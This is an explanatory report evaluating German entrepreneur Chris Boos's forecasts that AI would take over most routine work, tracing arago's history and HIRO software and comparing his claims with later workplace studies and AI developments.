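# Chris Boos on AI, routine work and the future of jobs

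## Who Chris Boos is and what the argument says

Hans-Christian "Chris" Boos, born in 1972, is a German computer scientist and entrepreneur. In 1995 he founded arago, a Frankfurt company that researched artificial intelligence (AI) and sold automation software. He later joined the Digital Council, a panel of outside experts that advised the German government from 2018 to 2021. In talks and interviews, mostly from those years, Boos argued that AI will take over most routine work, meaning work that follows a known process and that people have already mastered. He said this would give people time for creative work and for one another. These statements are now five to eight years old, so they are easier to check than most forecasts about AI.

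### arago from 1995 to 2018

Boos studied at ETH Zurich and the Technical University of Darmstadt, according to *Hans-Christian Boos*, a page announcing a May 2018 talk at the Austrian business school MCI. In an undated interview whose contents point to 2017 or 2018, he told Phil Fersht, founder of the firm HfS Research, that he had wanted to do AI research at a university. But academic research struck him as slow because of how it is funded, so he chose to do the work inside a company, where he could set the pace. His goal was general AI, software that can deal with many kinds of problem instead of one, and he said he had always believed that general AI "is all about automation". The timing was poor because 1995, as Boos recalled, fell in an "AI winter", one of the periods when researchers and businesses wanted nothing to do with the field.

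With no outside money for the research, arago split itself down the middle. One half did research and the other half took on paid projects, which covered the research costs and also gave the researchers real businesses in which to try out their software. One early project was, by Boos's account, the first online banking on the web in Europe. He credits the whole model to an uncle who founded the company with him. (The NOAH Conference's *NOAH15 Berlin Speaker Book*, from 2015, lists five founders, Boos among them.)

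The interview with Fersht also contains Boos's own chronology of the company:

- From 1995 to 2008 arago did "pure research".
- From 2008 it used its own tools to automate IT operations, the daily running of a company's computers and networks. By 2014 it had slowly turned those tools into a product and put them to work at some customers.
- From 2014 it expanded the IT business and collected data describing companies in many industries.
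- In 2017 it began to apply its AI outside IT. One of the new uses was feeding animals, an idea that Boos said would have sounded to him like news of an alien landing a year earlier.

The investment firm KKR put money into arago in 2014, the same year as the expansion, and Boos later bought KKR out, according to a company announcement reposted by ChartExchange. By 2018, arago's customers included IT service providers, banks, and telecommunications and metals companies, according to MCI. Its product was HIRO, a platform that combines machine reasoning with machine learning.

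This history matters for judging what Boos said about work in general. For about nine years, his commercial experience of automation came from IT operations, where work is already done and recorded on computers. Boos saw this as an advantage, telling Fersht that IT operations data "describe everything a company is doing". That may be true of a bank. But IT is also about the easiest place to try automation, and when Boos began making broad claims about the economy, arago had only about a year of experience in other fields.

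### The Digital Council

The Digital Council (*Digitalrat*) could only give advice. In May 2021, two of its members, Stephanie Kaiser and Ijad Madisch, described how it worked on the German government's podcast, *Aus Regierungskreisen*. Its nine members chose five topics because digitalisation as a whole seemed too broad to make progress on. One or two members prepared each topic, then all nine debated it, often rejecting the first two ideas. The council presented the result to the chancellor and several ministers.

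Some of the council's advice led to action. Kaiser's examples were the founding of DigitalService4Germany, a federally owned software company, and a series of workshops for state secretaries, the senior officials just below the ministers. Another member pushed for a common identifier that would let public offices match their records. The council's work was due to end with the parliamentary term in autumn 2021.

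Innovators Magazine mentions Boos's membership on a podcast page from the time of the Covid lockdowns, when he was looking for ways to use technology to ease restrictions. His seat shows that the government wanted his advice on digital policy, but not that ministers shared his view of the future of work. The projects that Kaiser and Madisch talked about were about modernising the state.

### The sale and liquidation of arago

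In August 2020 the Swiss cybersecurity company WISeKey agreed to invest $5.5 million in arago for a 5 per cent stake, which valued arago at $110 million (AIwire, *WISeKey Invests $5.5M in German AI ARAGO for 5% Stake*, 2020). Three months later WISeKey (2020) announced an agreement to take 51 per cent by converting its loan commitments into shares and guaranteeing arago's existing debts, which suggests that arago was short of cash. The takeover went ahead around 1 February 2021. Boos, the only other shareholder, joined WISeKey's board, and WISeKey (2021) planned to buy his 49 per cent with its own shares and merge the two businesses.

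The merger never happened. During 2021 WISeKey put $13.5 million into arago, including the original purchase, and cut its costs heavily. WISeKey's *Consolidated Financial Statements* for 2022 show that arago had sales of $4.6 million in 2021 and lost about $5.5 million before non-operating items. In April 2022 WISeKey (2022) announced that it was selling its 51 per cent stake to a group of German investors led by Boos, through an investment company named OGARA. They were to pay €25.5 million, which implies a value of about €50 million for the whole company. Boos was to leave WISeKey's board.

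WISeKey handed over the shares on 24 June, before receiving any money. It expected payment in the third quarter (WISeKey, 2022). In its accounts, WISeKey said it had hurried because arago was using up cash so quickly. The buyers had still not paid at the end of 2022, and WISeKey wrote off the entire price.

The last solid information about the company comes from WISeKey's *Annual Report 2022*, published in spring 2023, which describes arago as "currently in liquidation". The report attributes the drain on cash largely to falling revenue. This account comes from a former owner that was waiting for its money and considering whether to seize arago's technology, over which it held a pledge. WISeKey's auditor examined the unpaid sale price and the write-off, but the remark about liquidation is in the chief executive's letter to shareholders, which the audit opinion did not cover.

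The end of arago is some evidence about the pace of automation, but it doesn't settle what AI will do to jobs in general, since companies with sound ideas often fail. Boos told Fersht that AI "based on today's tech" could already automate tasks, even ones that came up only once and that nobody had posed in that form before. If arago could offer that reliably and cheaply, large firms would probably have bought a great deal of it. Three or four years later, its sales were a few million dollars a year, which is hard to reconcile with his claim, though weak marketing or the pandemic could also explain part of the shortfall.

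The public sources found for this report include no dated statement by Boos from after 2022, and so nothing on his view of the AI systems that have appeared since. Newer web pages mostly repeat old biographies. In May 2026, the speaker agency page *Hans-Christian (Chris) Boos*, on Expert Marketplace, still presented him as chief executive of arago and a member of the Digital Council. In June 2025, Eventible's *Hans-Christian Boos* correctly called him a "former member" of the council but still listed him as managing director of arago. Pirate Security Conference's *Chris Boos*, on a website headed 2026, gives his year of birth and a German version of the text that MCI used in 2018, with HIRO misspelled as "AIRO". None of these pages is evidence of what Boos thinks now, or even that he appeared at an event in the year on the page.

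### The argument in four steps

The argument itself has to come from the older interviews and talk announcements. Put together, it runs as follows.

1. **Most work in firms follows processes.** This is a claim about the present. Boos made it in March 2018 in an interview with a consultancy, Roland Berger's *Reinventing your company for the digital age with AI* (2018), where he put the share at about 80 per cent.
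2. **Machines can run processes.** This is a forecast. From the share of business that follows processes, Boos concluded in the Roland Berger interview that AI could run the same share of industry. To Fersht he added a limit: people must have mastered the process first, and it must not consist entirely of language.
3. **This frees human time.** This is partly a forecast and partly a hope. If a machine does work that people used to do, the hours of human labour needed for that work go down, and that much is arithmetic. That the people concerned will have those hours for themselves, on full pay, is a hope.
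4. **People will use that time for creative work and for each other.** This is a hope. MCI's announcement describes it as Boos's mission to free up time "for creativity and innovative thinking". The part about other people has thinner support: an undated talk description at Expert Marketplace, which promises more time for education and relationships.

Different kinds of evidence bear on these steps. One could test the first by watching what people in offices and factories do all day, and the second by giving the work to machines. The third depends on what employers do with the time saved. They can shorten the working week, give their staff other work, or cut the payroll, and we can't predict their choice from facts about software. The fourth would remain uncertain even if every employer were generous, because people use free time in many different ways.

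Boos gave a reason why human creativity would stay in demand. In August 2018 he said, in Deutsche Telekom's *We do not all learn to be a programmer*, that AI can come up with new solutions but only on the basis of experience, and that it is people who have the experiences. On this view, AI needs a steady supply of new human experiences and ideas, which gives firms a reason to pay for some creative work. But a small number of inventive employees might be enough to supply a great many machines.

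Boos made his living selling the kind of automation he recommends, and he advised firms to stop running pilot projects and put AI straight into production. His commercial interest is a reason to check his claims, but it does not refute them.

### Tasks and jobs

Much of the disagreement about automation comes from confusing tasks with jobs. A task is one piece of work, such as entering an invoice or resetting a password, and a job is the set of tasks one person does. Software that takes over a task changes every job that includes it, but a job disappears only if the remaining tasks are too few, or worth too little, for the employer to keep paying someone to do them.

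Suppose ten clerks each spend half the week entering invoices and the other half sorting out disputes with suppliers, and software takes over the invoices. The firm could keep all ten clerks and use the freed time for handling disputes more carefully or for new work. It could also give all the disputes to five clerks and dismiss the other five. The same software could therefore leave ten jobs or five, depending on what the firm decides.

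Boos usually spoke of tasks rather than jobs. In the interview with Fersht, he said that AI could outperform people at "tasks we have already mastered", and compared this to a crane, which can lift more than he can but which he has no wish to become. The comparison works well for tasks, since few people miss carrying bricks up a ladder, but less well for jobs, because someone who carried bricks for a living had more to lose from the crane than Boos did. His estimate that machines would probably do 80 per cent of "what we are doing today" is also about activity, and doesn't imply any particular rate of unemployment.

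According to one talk description at Expert Marketplace, AI will take over "almost any job in a few decades", which goes far beyond anything in the interview with Fersht. The description is undated and may be the agency's wording. The dated interviews are a better guide than the speaker pages to what Boos was claiming. In them, his claim is about work that people already know how to do.

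## Why Boos expects machines to do most of today's work

Boos usually estimated that machines could take over 80 per cent of work. But he applied the figure to different things on different occasions, and there is less evidence for the broader claims.

### Where the 80 per cent comes from

The figure first appears as a product target. In 2015 the NOAH Conference speaker book described AutoPilot, then arago's main product, as "aiming to complete 80 percent of all IT service management tasks" on its own. These tasks include fixing faults and dealing with requests from staff, and anyone can check the target by counting how many the software finishes without help. The target was ambitious. Almato, a software company that sells a comparable system called Bardioc, reports in its customer story *85 % schnellere Ticket-Bearbeitung mit Service-Desk-Automatisierung* that 41 per cent of service-desk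 tickets were handled automatically after six months, and vendors tend to publish their better results.

By March 2018, in the Roland Berger interview, Boos was applying the 80 per cent figure to "today's industry", including services. He gave no source for his premise that processes govern that much of business. His conclusion doesn't follow from it either, because a process can govern a piece of work without specifying how to do every part of it. An insurer's claims process sets out who reviews a claim and in what order, but one of the steps may be to judge whether the customer is lying.

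Boos gave the broadest version of his claim to Fersht, describing the figure as a share of everything "we" do today. The surrounding sentences are about company processes, so "we" most likely means people working in firms. In that interview, Boos refers to 2017 as past and early 2019 as still to come, so it probably dates from late 2017 or 2018. Fersht's firm and arago were already working together by then, and held a joint webinar on 30 October 2017 (HfS Research, *Deconstructing AI for the Digital Journey*, 2017). The interview may be older than the Roland Berger one, so we can't say that Boos grew bolder between the two.

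Boos did offer some evidence from outside IT for his wider claims. His slides from a talk in Bad Homburg, *Artificial Intelligence* (Boos, 2019), list three times more prime-quality chicken and an insurance package produced 150 times faster. He doesn't name the customers or explain the measurements in the slides. Even if accurate, these results measure output and speed, and can't be converted into a share of tasks.

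*Of Economic Disruption and Artificial Intelligence*, an earlier set of slides (Boos, 2018), also uses the figure of 80 per cent, but for the rate at which arago could re-use recorded know-how within one organisation. Across organisations the rate was 33 per cent. This is awkward for Boos's argument because it suggests arago had to teach its software a great deal afresh at each new customer, even within a familiar industry.

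Later estimates are lower, but not wildly so. The ethicist Peter Kirchschlaeger expects AI to eliminate up to 70 per cent of professional tasks, according to the University of Lucerne's *'AI' will eliminate up to 70 Percent of all Professional Tasks* (2025). Digicomp's *Neue Jobrollen durch AI Agents* (2026) cites a McKinsey Global Institute estimate that 57 per cent of working hours could technically be automated. The sociologist Cornelius Schubert says in TU Dortmund's *What jobs can be replaced by AI?* that computers have already taken over much of the routine work. If so, the remaining work is harder to automate than a count of "processes" would suggest, which counts against all these estimates.

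### How HIRO works

HIRO relies mainly on machine reasoning, which is one of the oldest ideas in AI. Early programs used decision trees, which set down in advance a single answer for every situation. Boos told Fersht why these failed: interesting problems have many solutions, and real information is often ambiguous, contradictory or wrong. HIRO stores small steps instead and puts them together anew for each task. According to Boos's Cambridge slides, it works roughly like this:

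1. An expert carries out a real task while someone asks how they did each step and why. Every step goes into the store as a separate "Knowledge Item".
2. When a new task comes in, the software looks at the situation, picks the most suitable step from the store and carries it out. It then looks at the changed situation and picks again, until it has finished.
3. Machine learning improves the choice where stored items overlap or contradict each other, or where the data contain errors.

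Almato's white paper *Bardioc Reasoning* illustrates the difference with a maze. A conventional script lists 13 moves, such as "go forward 1" and "turn left", and works for only one maze. Two Knowledge Items can replace it: keep your right hand on the wall and walk forward, and if you can't go forward, turn 90 degrees to the left. These get you out of any maze without loops, even if someone moves the walls while you walk. The route is longer than the scripted one at first, but the software shortens it over repeated runs.

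Boos calls this "exponentially effective" in his slides, since every new item can combine with all the old ones. Ten items can form 30,240 different sequences of five, and twenty items can form about 1.86 million. But most of those sequences are useless, so a larger store also gives the software more ways to go wrong. Boos acknowledged to Fersht that in older systems the effort of maintaining the knowledge had grown exponentially while the benefit grew much more slowly. He expected the combination with machine learning to help, but gave no figures for HIRO's upkeep.

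### The Freeciv demonstration

arago showed off the method with Freeciv, a free strategy game modelled on *Civilization*, in which players found cities, develop technologies and fight wars. Deppe (2016), in *KI-Nachhilfe aus Deutschland*, an article in the German magazine *GameStar*, describes the training. The first volunteers began playing online in August 2016, and by November there were ten. Each had a "buddy" at arago who logged the moves and asked the reasons for them. The answers became Knowledge Items on questions such as where to build a city or when to declare war.

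HIRO played badly at first. When enemy armoured infantry entered its territory, it built a submarine in a small inland lake. Within weeks it was much better. Its human opponents laughed at a railway it had laid from North Korea through Asia and Europe to North America, until it used the line to move its troops to the American front. The developers also changed the map, for example by joining South America to Africa, to see how HIRO handled unfamiliar conditions.

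In December, Arago (2016) announced that HIRO had defeated human players, having already become unbeatable for the game's built-in opponent. The announcement gives no win rate, but Martindale, crediting TechCrunch in *Learning by playing*, reports that HIRO had beaten 80 per cent of the people it had played. Neither Arago nor Martindale gives the number of games or the strength of the opponents. If HIRO played only ten games and won eight, its true win rate could lie between about 44 and 97 per cent. By contrast, OpenAI Five, which played *Dota 2*, won 99.4 per cent of 7,215 games against the public, according to *Our New DoTA-Playing Overlords*.

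Freeciv players might have settled the matter themselves with arago's finished opponent. In a call for volunteers, which a player reposted on the game's forum (mir3x, in *Want to Help Create a Better AI?*), the company said it would like to give the opponent to the community. Another member asked in 2018 whether it ever had, and nobody said yes.

Even a well-documented win rate of 80 per cent would not support Boos's forecast about 80 per cent of work, because the win rate is a share of opponents and the forecast concerns a share of tasks. The match between the numbers is a coincidence. A program could beat everyone at Freeciv and still be useless in an office. Any conclusion about jobs would require a further inference from tasks to jobs.

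The game would matter for work if skills learned in it carried over. In FIPP's *The difference between artificial intelligence and automation*, an interview from 2018, Boos claimed that arago had applied what its AI learned in a strategy game to an investment fund. He said that choosing where to build a city is "exactly the same process" as choosing which property to buy, if you describe the context well. Describing the context is most of the difficulty, because Freeciv supplies the facts a player may know in a fixed form, whereas in a property market somebody has to decide which facts matter and then find them. Experts disagree about how far such skills transfer. Science News' *AI can learn real-world skills from playing StarCraft and Minecraft* raises the possibility that AIs that can manage many workers in a game could help run companies. Some of the experts in Axios' *Two new AI systems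 beat humans at complex games* (2022) thought the rules of games were too specific for that.

### The end of the industrial age

Boos went much further and concluded from the method that AI would end the industrial age. He made this claim in his 2019 slides, and it was still the title of a keynote he was due to give in October 2021, it-sa 365's *AI will end the Industrial Age* (2021).

Boos argues that a factory or a conventional program is so expensive to build that it has to do the same thing many times, which forces firms to standardise. He quoted Henry Ford's remark that customers could have a car in any colour so long as it was black. In his slides, he promised that with AI "you can have any color – period!"

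Boos said that AI would automate tasks "even if they only occur once". This can make financial sense if different tasks share re-usable steps. If a script costs €5,000 to write and saves €10 of labour each time it runs, it must run 500 times to recover its cost, so it isn't worth writing for a task that comes up only once. But if the €5,000 is spent on teaching software a set of re-usable steps, every task that uses them helps to recover the cost, even if all 500 tasks are different.

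The reasoning is sound but incomplete, and firms still use it to sell software. Almato's *No Reasoning? → No Reason for AI!* offers automation for "highly variable, low-volume, or one-off scenarios". But economies of scale, which Boos's slides identify with the industrial age, still apply to the know-how, if no longer to the product. A firm that can spread the cost of teaching over more tasks still has an advantage. The steps also have to be familiar, even when the task is new. When Bardioc gets stuck, according to the white paper, it needs additional Knowledge Items, which come from people.

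### Language and the machine-learning bubble

Boos made one large exception to his forecast, for processes based entirely on language. He told Fersht that machine learning could not yet "learn" the meaning of language, because so much depends on context that the words leave out. He said chatbots worked only where the conversation was predictable, such as on a phone line for calling in sick.

That was a fair description of the chatbots of the time, but the exception no longer holds. Language models learn by predicting what comes next in huge amounts of text. As of December 2026, they hold open-ended conversations and also work as agents that use other software and carry out long series of steps. They often finish programming tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. People still disagree about whether the models understand what they read, but they can do a great deal of reading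 and writing work.

This strengthens Boos's conclusion but weakens his account of how machines would get there. In his 2019 slides, he wrote that AI was "not about finding patterns and making predictions", but prediction turned out to be the basis of the most capable systems. An agent chooses one step after another, much as HIRO did, but it gets most of its know-how from text and from practice during training, while arago had to ask experts for their reasons. There had been a small sign of this in *Civilization* itself, when a program built by researchers got better at the game by reading the manual, according to PC Gamer.

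Recorded know-how may still be useful. Almato argues in a white paper that language models can answer the same question differently each time, invent facts and leave no clear trail of reasons, problems that matter in a regulated business. Almato is selling the alternative, but the problems are real. A firm could also use a language model to deal with people and a store of approved steps to determine what the software may do.

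Boos also forecast that a machine-learning bubble would burst in early 2019, once the field reached the limits of its data. In April of that year Fortune (2019) reported that OpenAI's system had beaten a human team at *Dota 2*. In October Fortune (2019) reported that AlphaStar, from the Google company DeepMind, could beat nearly everyone at *StarCraft II*. Both systems used neural networks, which Boos thought overrated. Winning games doesn't rule out a financial bubble, but investment also continued. In November 2026 "The AI Boom's Two Engines", by the economist Jason Furman, described a data-centre boom set to be among the largest peacetime investment booms in US history. That boom could still end in a crash, but years later than Boos forecast.

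### Machines' share of tasks in 2025

In his 2019 slides, Boos cites a forecast from the World Economic Forum's *Future of Jobs Report 2018*. According to the slides, machines did 29 per cent of all tasks in 2018 and would do 42 per cent in 2022 and 52 per cent in 2025.

The Forum's *Future of Jobs Report 2025* has much lower figures. Employers told the Forum that technology did 22 per cent of tasks mainly on its own, people did 47 per cent mainly on their own, and the two did 30 per cent together. The older figures had no separate category for shared work, so the drop from 29 to 22 per cent doesn't mean that machines do less than before. Dividing the shared work equally gives machines 37 per cent, which is 15 points below the forecast. Their share reaches 52 per cent only if one counts every shared task as the machine's, which would be wrong for Boos's purposes because a task that still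 needs a person frees only some of that person's time.

### Pilot projects and productivity

Boos blamed the slow pace on companies, which is why he wanted an end to pilot projects. He was still complaining in Wohnungswirtschaft heute's *Von der Steinzeit bis ins Weltall* (2021) that German firms were so good at their industrial processes that they used AI only to improve what they already had, and stuck to prototypes when it came to fundamental change. His Cambridge slides had allowed only two to three years for moving to a new business model.

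Firms had good reasons to be more careful. In *Artificial Intelligence for the Real World*, Davenport and Ronanki (2018) warned them not to start with "moon shots". Their example was the MD Anderson Cancer Center, which spent more than $62 million on a system for recommending cancer treatments, then put it on hold without ever having used it on patients. Boos told Roland Berger that he also wanted firms to begin with modest efficiency projects, so the disagreement is about how much to test. Skipping the pilot makes sense if the software is reliable and mistakes do little damage, but neither may be true in a hospital.

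Companies may also be slow because they have to reorganise before AI is of much use to them. The *‘tech economics’ directory* on gwern.net attributes slow productivity growth to firms being "hardwired to use humans as the basic building block". It calls robotic process automation, in which software operates existing programs much as a clerk would, an absurd result of leaving the firm as it is. Boos had recommended this technique to Fersht as a transition technology.

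Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan take a similar view of the current boom in "The missing quadrant in responses to AI" (November 2026). They expect AI to keep improving quickly, but argue that the pace of its effects will depend more on human and organisational change than on capability. They also see a "growing chasm" between how well AI does on tasks with verifiable results and on open-ended ones. Much of the work in IT operations, where arago started, is verifiable, since it is easy to check whether a server is working again. Boos was right that applying AI would be a bottleneck. But if Kapoor and colleagues are right about the cause, banning pilots would not remove it, because a firm that goes straight into production still has to redesign the work around the software.

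Productivity statistics also suggest that change has been slow. Furman estimated in November 2026 that building data centres had so far raised US GDP by about 0.3 per cent, but that gain came from constructing AI's infrastructure, and he called the signs of productivity gains from AI "debatable and not large". In his 2019 slides, Boos gave a fifteenfold rise in transport and logistics productivity from self-driving vehicles as the *pessimistic* estimate. The economist Carl Benedikt Frey, in a conversation published by Info-Tech Research Group, points out that earlier breakthroughs, from the Industrial Revolution to the computer, did not automatically bring sustained productivity growth either. Large gains may still come. But if machines had already taken over most of the work people did in 2018, the same output would now need far fewer hours of labour, and the statistics would probably show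 it.

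## What is left for people to do

In the August 2018 interview with Deutsche Telekom, Boos called it a misconception that machines will take over all our jobs. Even if they did everything people do today, he said, there would still be jobs, because "there are plenty of things that need to be done". He compared the change to the arrival of the steam engine, which he thought had not harmed humankind but had forced people through a difficult move from one economy to another.

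Boos is right that plenty needs doing, but that doesn't guarantee paid work, because a need becomes a job only when somebody pays for it. Visiting an old man who would like company in the afternoons is a job only if he, his family or the state can pay the visitor. And if many people lose their wages to automation, they will have less to spend on each other's services.

### Two kinds of future work

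In his 2019 slides, Boos divided future work into two kinds. Some people will be "putting a smile on other people's face". He named no occupations for this group, but nursing, teaching and running a restaurant would presumably count. The rest will create new things as artists, inventors or pioneers. He defined artists as people with the courage to leave the mainstream, inventors as people who solve problems with technology, and pioneers as people who need more risk than others to be happy.

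These definitions describe temperaments more than occupations, which is a problem for anyone whose job is about to change. A claims clerk who loses most of her tasks to software doesn't start to enjoy risk, and she may have chosen insurance because it was steady. Work with other people is open to far more of us, but much of it is badly paid today. Boos didn't say what would change that.

In an interview published by bpb, Germany's Federal Agency for Civic Education, another speaker also expects people to use the room that automation creates to invent new things, and expects work with patients and old people to become more important as office routine loses value. Boos knew that others were gloomier. One of his slides collects forecasts for the US job market, the worst of which is that 80 million jobs will disappear.

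### How a firm gets from saved time to new work

In the Roland Berger interview, Boos said that established firms feel threatened by platform companies, such as large online marketplaces, which stand between producers and their customers. Whoever deals with the customer has control and earns the margin. According to Boos's 2019 slides, an established company has to hand over much of its margin to the capital market and has very little cash left to invest, while a platform has plenty and no urgent need to choose between projects.

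Boos advised companies to automate their existing business first. AI "cannot create their new business model", he said, but it can keep a company doing what it already does well while its people still have the time and money to think of a new one. Under this plan, automation mainly gives the firm time, and the staff benefit if the new business needs them.

Boos didn't discuss one difficulty with this. If a company keeps everyone on full pay, automation gives it spare hours but no extra cash, unless it also sells more. If it wants cash, it has to cut the payroll, which leaves fewer people to work on the new business. It can also take part of the saving as cash and part as staff time.

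In 2021, Boos told Wohnungswirtschaft heute that when a machine takes over a task from a person, it frees up time more or less automatically. But he said creative freedom arises only if "we" also give the people whose creativity has become available a job in which to use it, and don't simply pocket the efficiency gains in the short term. The rest of his argument depends on this condition.

Boos gave no reason to expect that employers would do this, and his own slides give a reason to doubt it. He wrote in them that established companies are under high pressure from the capital market and other outsiders. A board under that pressure will find it hard to leave the savings untouched for several years while former clerks look for a new business model.

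A hypothetical firm shows how much new work the condition would require. It has 100 staff who each work 40 hours a week, or 4,000 hours in total. Software takes over 80 per cent of those hours, the share Boos usually gave, and the remaining 800 are enough for 20 full-time jobs. To keep all 100 people on the same kind of work, the firm would have to produce and sell five times as much, because each unit now takes a fifth of the labour. If sales stayed the same, 80 people would need new work, and if sales doubled, 60 would.

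| Hours automated | Full-time jobs left at the same output | Output needed to keep all 100 on the same work |
|---|---|---|
| 20 per cent | 80 | 1.25 times |
| 50 per cent | 50 | 2 times |
| 80 per cent | 20 | 5 times |
| 90 per cent | 10 | 10 times |

Lower prices would help sales, but probably not enough to keep everyone employed. If wages make up half the price of a product, a firm that automates 80 per cent of its hours can cut that price by only 40 per cent without reducing its margin, even if the software is free. It would then have to sell five times as much to need the same hours of work, and few products sell that much better at 40 per cent off. A firm that automates a fifth of its hours can hope to keep its staff busy by selling more. At 80 per cent, keeping them depends almost entirely on inventing new kinds of work, so Boos's promise to people becomes harder to keep the more accurate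 he was about machines.

### Whether new ideas need people

Boos expected creative work to stay in demand because he thought AI depends on human experience. Without that experience, he told Deutsche Telekom, "nothing new can come into being". Developments in mathematics in the autumn of 2026 cast serious doubt on this claim.

3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether *n* switches can be set to meet a list of conditions, each involving three of the switches. Trying every setting takes up to 2^*n* attempts, about 10^30 for 100 switches. According to the Exponential Time Hypothesis of 1999, no method could avoid this kind of exponential growth. In October 2026, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (Anthropic, 2026) refuted the hypothesis with an algorithm whose exponent grows more slowly than *n*. The algorithm also counts how many settings work. An internal research version of Anthropic's Claude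 model found the core of the algorithm without human input, and a computer can check a version of the proof. The paper's web page describes the extent of human understanding as "some parts".

Earlier that month OpenAI had released 372 mathematical results, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how close fast algorithms can get to the best solution of a hard problem. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, writes that his wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had worked towards a proof for as long as he had known her. She found the paper horribly written, with irrelevant citations, and needed AI help to read it at all. But she also wrote that the proof "invents a completely new bizarre code" and called it "alien craziness", so an expert in the field saw something new in it. According to *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*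 (Aaronson, 2026), Levent Alpöge used Anthropic models in November to prove the Generalised Riemann Hypothesis in 17.4 million lines of computer-checkable code.

A weak version of Boos's claim still holds, since the models learned from human writing and Anthropic's paper lists 92 references. But his premise would secure jobs only if machines continued to need *new* human experience. In mathematics they can work with much less of it, because a proof checker can check whether a model's idea works without human review.

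Most creative work cannot be checked by software the way a mathematical proof can. Nobody can verify a novel, and a business idea may take years to fail. The mathematical results are therefore poor evidence about artists, and about pioneers, whose contribution, as Boos defined it, is partly the willingness to take a risk. The results are most relevant to inventors, whose jobs Boos, an engineer, might have thought the safest.

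It is unclear what mathematicians will do now. Moshkovitz thought the field might become "heavenly" for people with vision and creative ideas, which AI could then check and carry out. Gasarch (2026), in *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts*, predicts that people will read, understand and if necessary repair the proofs, and write versions that enlighten the reader. He also mentions that his co-blogger Lance Fortnow asked Claude for a better write-up of the Unique Games proof and got one, so AI can do some of the explaining too. For at least some researchers, being first was part of what made the work worth doing. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on 'Unique Games' Proof* (2026) reports that three computer scientists rushed to publish a milestone result of their own when they heard rumours of the AI proof.

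Boos makes a stronger case for his other kind of future work, which people value because a person does it. A machine can't take over this work by doing it better. Crowds still turn out for marathons, even though a motorcycle is faster than any runner. Much of care, teaching and live performance is like this, though not every task in those jobs is. A patient may want a human nurse at the bedside but not mind whether a person or a machine writes up the notes.

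### What researchers found in offices

A general search on Boos found no one in the German press, the unions or academic research who criticises him by name. This is only weak evidence that he has no such critics, because the search didn't cover press or union archives. The researchers below don't mention Boos, but they criticise the kind of argument he made, and some of their evidence supports him.

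The most useful study is *Bots im Büro* (Lühr and Kämpf, 2025), carried out at the Institute for Social Science Research (ISF) in Munich with funding from the Hans Böckler Foundation, which is close to the trade unions. It covers 21 cases in IT, services and manufacturing, and draws on 82 interviews from 2017 to 2023 with 35 employees, 26 managers and 21 members of works councils, the elected bodies that represent staff in German firms. The companies and unions helped to find the interviewees, so we can't tell from the sample how common each outcome is. The cases do show how the same kind of software can lead to very different jobs.

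In the payroll department of a large IT company, chatbots and software robots saved about 40 per cent of staff capacity. A considerable number of the clerks left the department, some for other jobs in the company. Those who stayed now analyse data instead of moving it about, train the robots and organise their own work in teams, and one layer of management is gone. For them Boos's forecast more or less came true. But keeping everyone on the old work would have required two-thirds more payslips, and a payroll office can't increase its output in response to automation.

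The opposite happened at a firm that handles payments for banks. Clerks used to investigate faulty cash-machine transactions, open a file, order the transfer and write to the customer. A software robot now does all of this. A few clerks stayed at their own request to check that the robot makes no mistakes, and Lühr and Kämpf compare them to stokers on an electric locomotive. The company was taking on no new customers, and management mainly wanted to cut staff costs. These clerks had plenty of free time but nothing creative to do with it, which is the case Boos's 2021 condition rules out.

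A third example shows how easily a good outcome could become a bad one. Energy suppliers each get between 30,000 and 300,000 meter readings a year that look wrong, depending on the size of the company, and clerks check every one by hand. Most turn out to be fine. According to the manager responsible for the software, a machine-learning model can release about 80 per cent of these readings automatically. That leaves the clerks with the cases that need thought, so their work is more interesting, but there is much less of it.

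Lühr and Kämpf conclude that jobs improve only if someone designs them to, and that the risk of job cuts is greatest where business is stagnating and costs dominate the company's strategy. They also found that AI projects tend to fail without the clerks' know-how, which clerks won't share if they expect to lose their jobs as a result. This gives employers a selfish reason to meet Boos's condition, at least while they are introducing the software. New jobs also appear. A summary of the study, Böckler Impuls' *KI braucht Mitsprache* (2025), mentions a car company where several thousand people now work on self-driving software.

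Other interviews suggest that the time AI saves doesn't always lead to different or deeper work. Fleck, Graus and Klinger interviewed 25 workers at two multinationals in 2018–2019 and 2021 for *Verändert Künstliche Intelligenz die Zukunft unserer Arbeit?* (2022), a policy brief from Maastricht University. Nine worked for a maker of electronic components that used AI to spot defects, though only two of them used it directly. The other 16 worked at a service company with a chatbot and search tool for personnel questions, and 14 of them answered such questions for a living. Twelve of the 14 said the tool made them more productive, but 11 said their tasks hadn't changed, and only one mentioned having more room to go into a subject in depth. Another said the saved time could be used to get more done or to leave 15 minutes early. The sample is very small and the tools were primitive by 2026 standards,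 but they date from the years when Boos was making his argument.

Newer tools may have the same effect for a different reason. In the Hans-Böckler-Stiftung's podcast *Wie profitieren Arbeitnehmer\*innen von KI?* (2025), the sociologist Florian Butollo describes marketing agencies whose clients expect more because they know the agencies use AI. Every agency faces the same demand, so they all produce more, and the hours that Boos wanted for creativity go into the extra work.

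Butollo also co-wrote *Die Symbiose von generativer KI und Arbeit* (Butollo, Gerber and colleagues, 2024), a discussion paper from the Weizenbaum Institute in Berlin. It presents five theses that the group meant to test in later research, rather than findings. One is that introducing AI creates work, because firms have to adapt their systems and staff have to find out by trial and error what the tools are good for. Another is that AI becomes useful only through people, who choose the task, judge the result and fit it to the context. The group also warns that AI now replaces some knowledge work that isn't routine, which doesn't fit Boos's division between routine and creative tasks. They see the translation market splitting into cheap machine output and demanding work for professionals.

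Some of this is already out of date. In 2024 the group wrote that most AI applications had trouble with logical reasoning, and that progress would probably reach its limits without a scientific breakthrough. After the proofs of autumn 2026, the claim about reasoning no longer describes the best systems. The point about context holds up better, because a model that can prove a theorem may still lack the information to explain why a particular customer is angry.

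### Jobs for beginners

If machines are taking over routine work, the effects should show up early among beginners, who do a lot of it. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) studied monthly records up to September 2025 from ADP, the largest US payroll software provider. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by 16 per cent relative to less exposed ones, after allowing for shocks that hit whole firms. Employment of experienced workers remained stable. The decline was concentrated in occupations where AI mainly automates work instead of assisting workers, and the number of jobs changed more than pay did.

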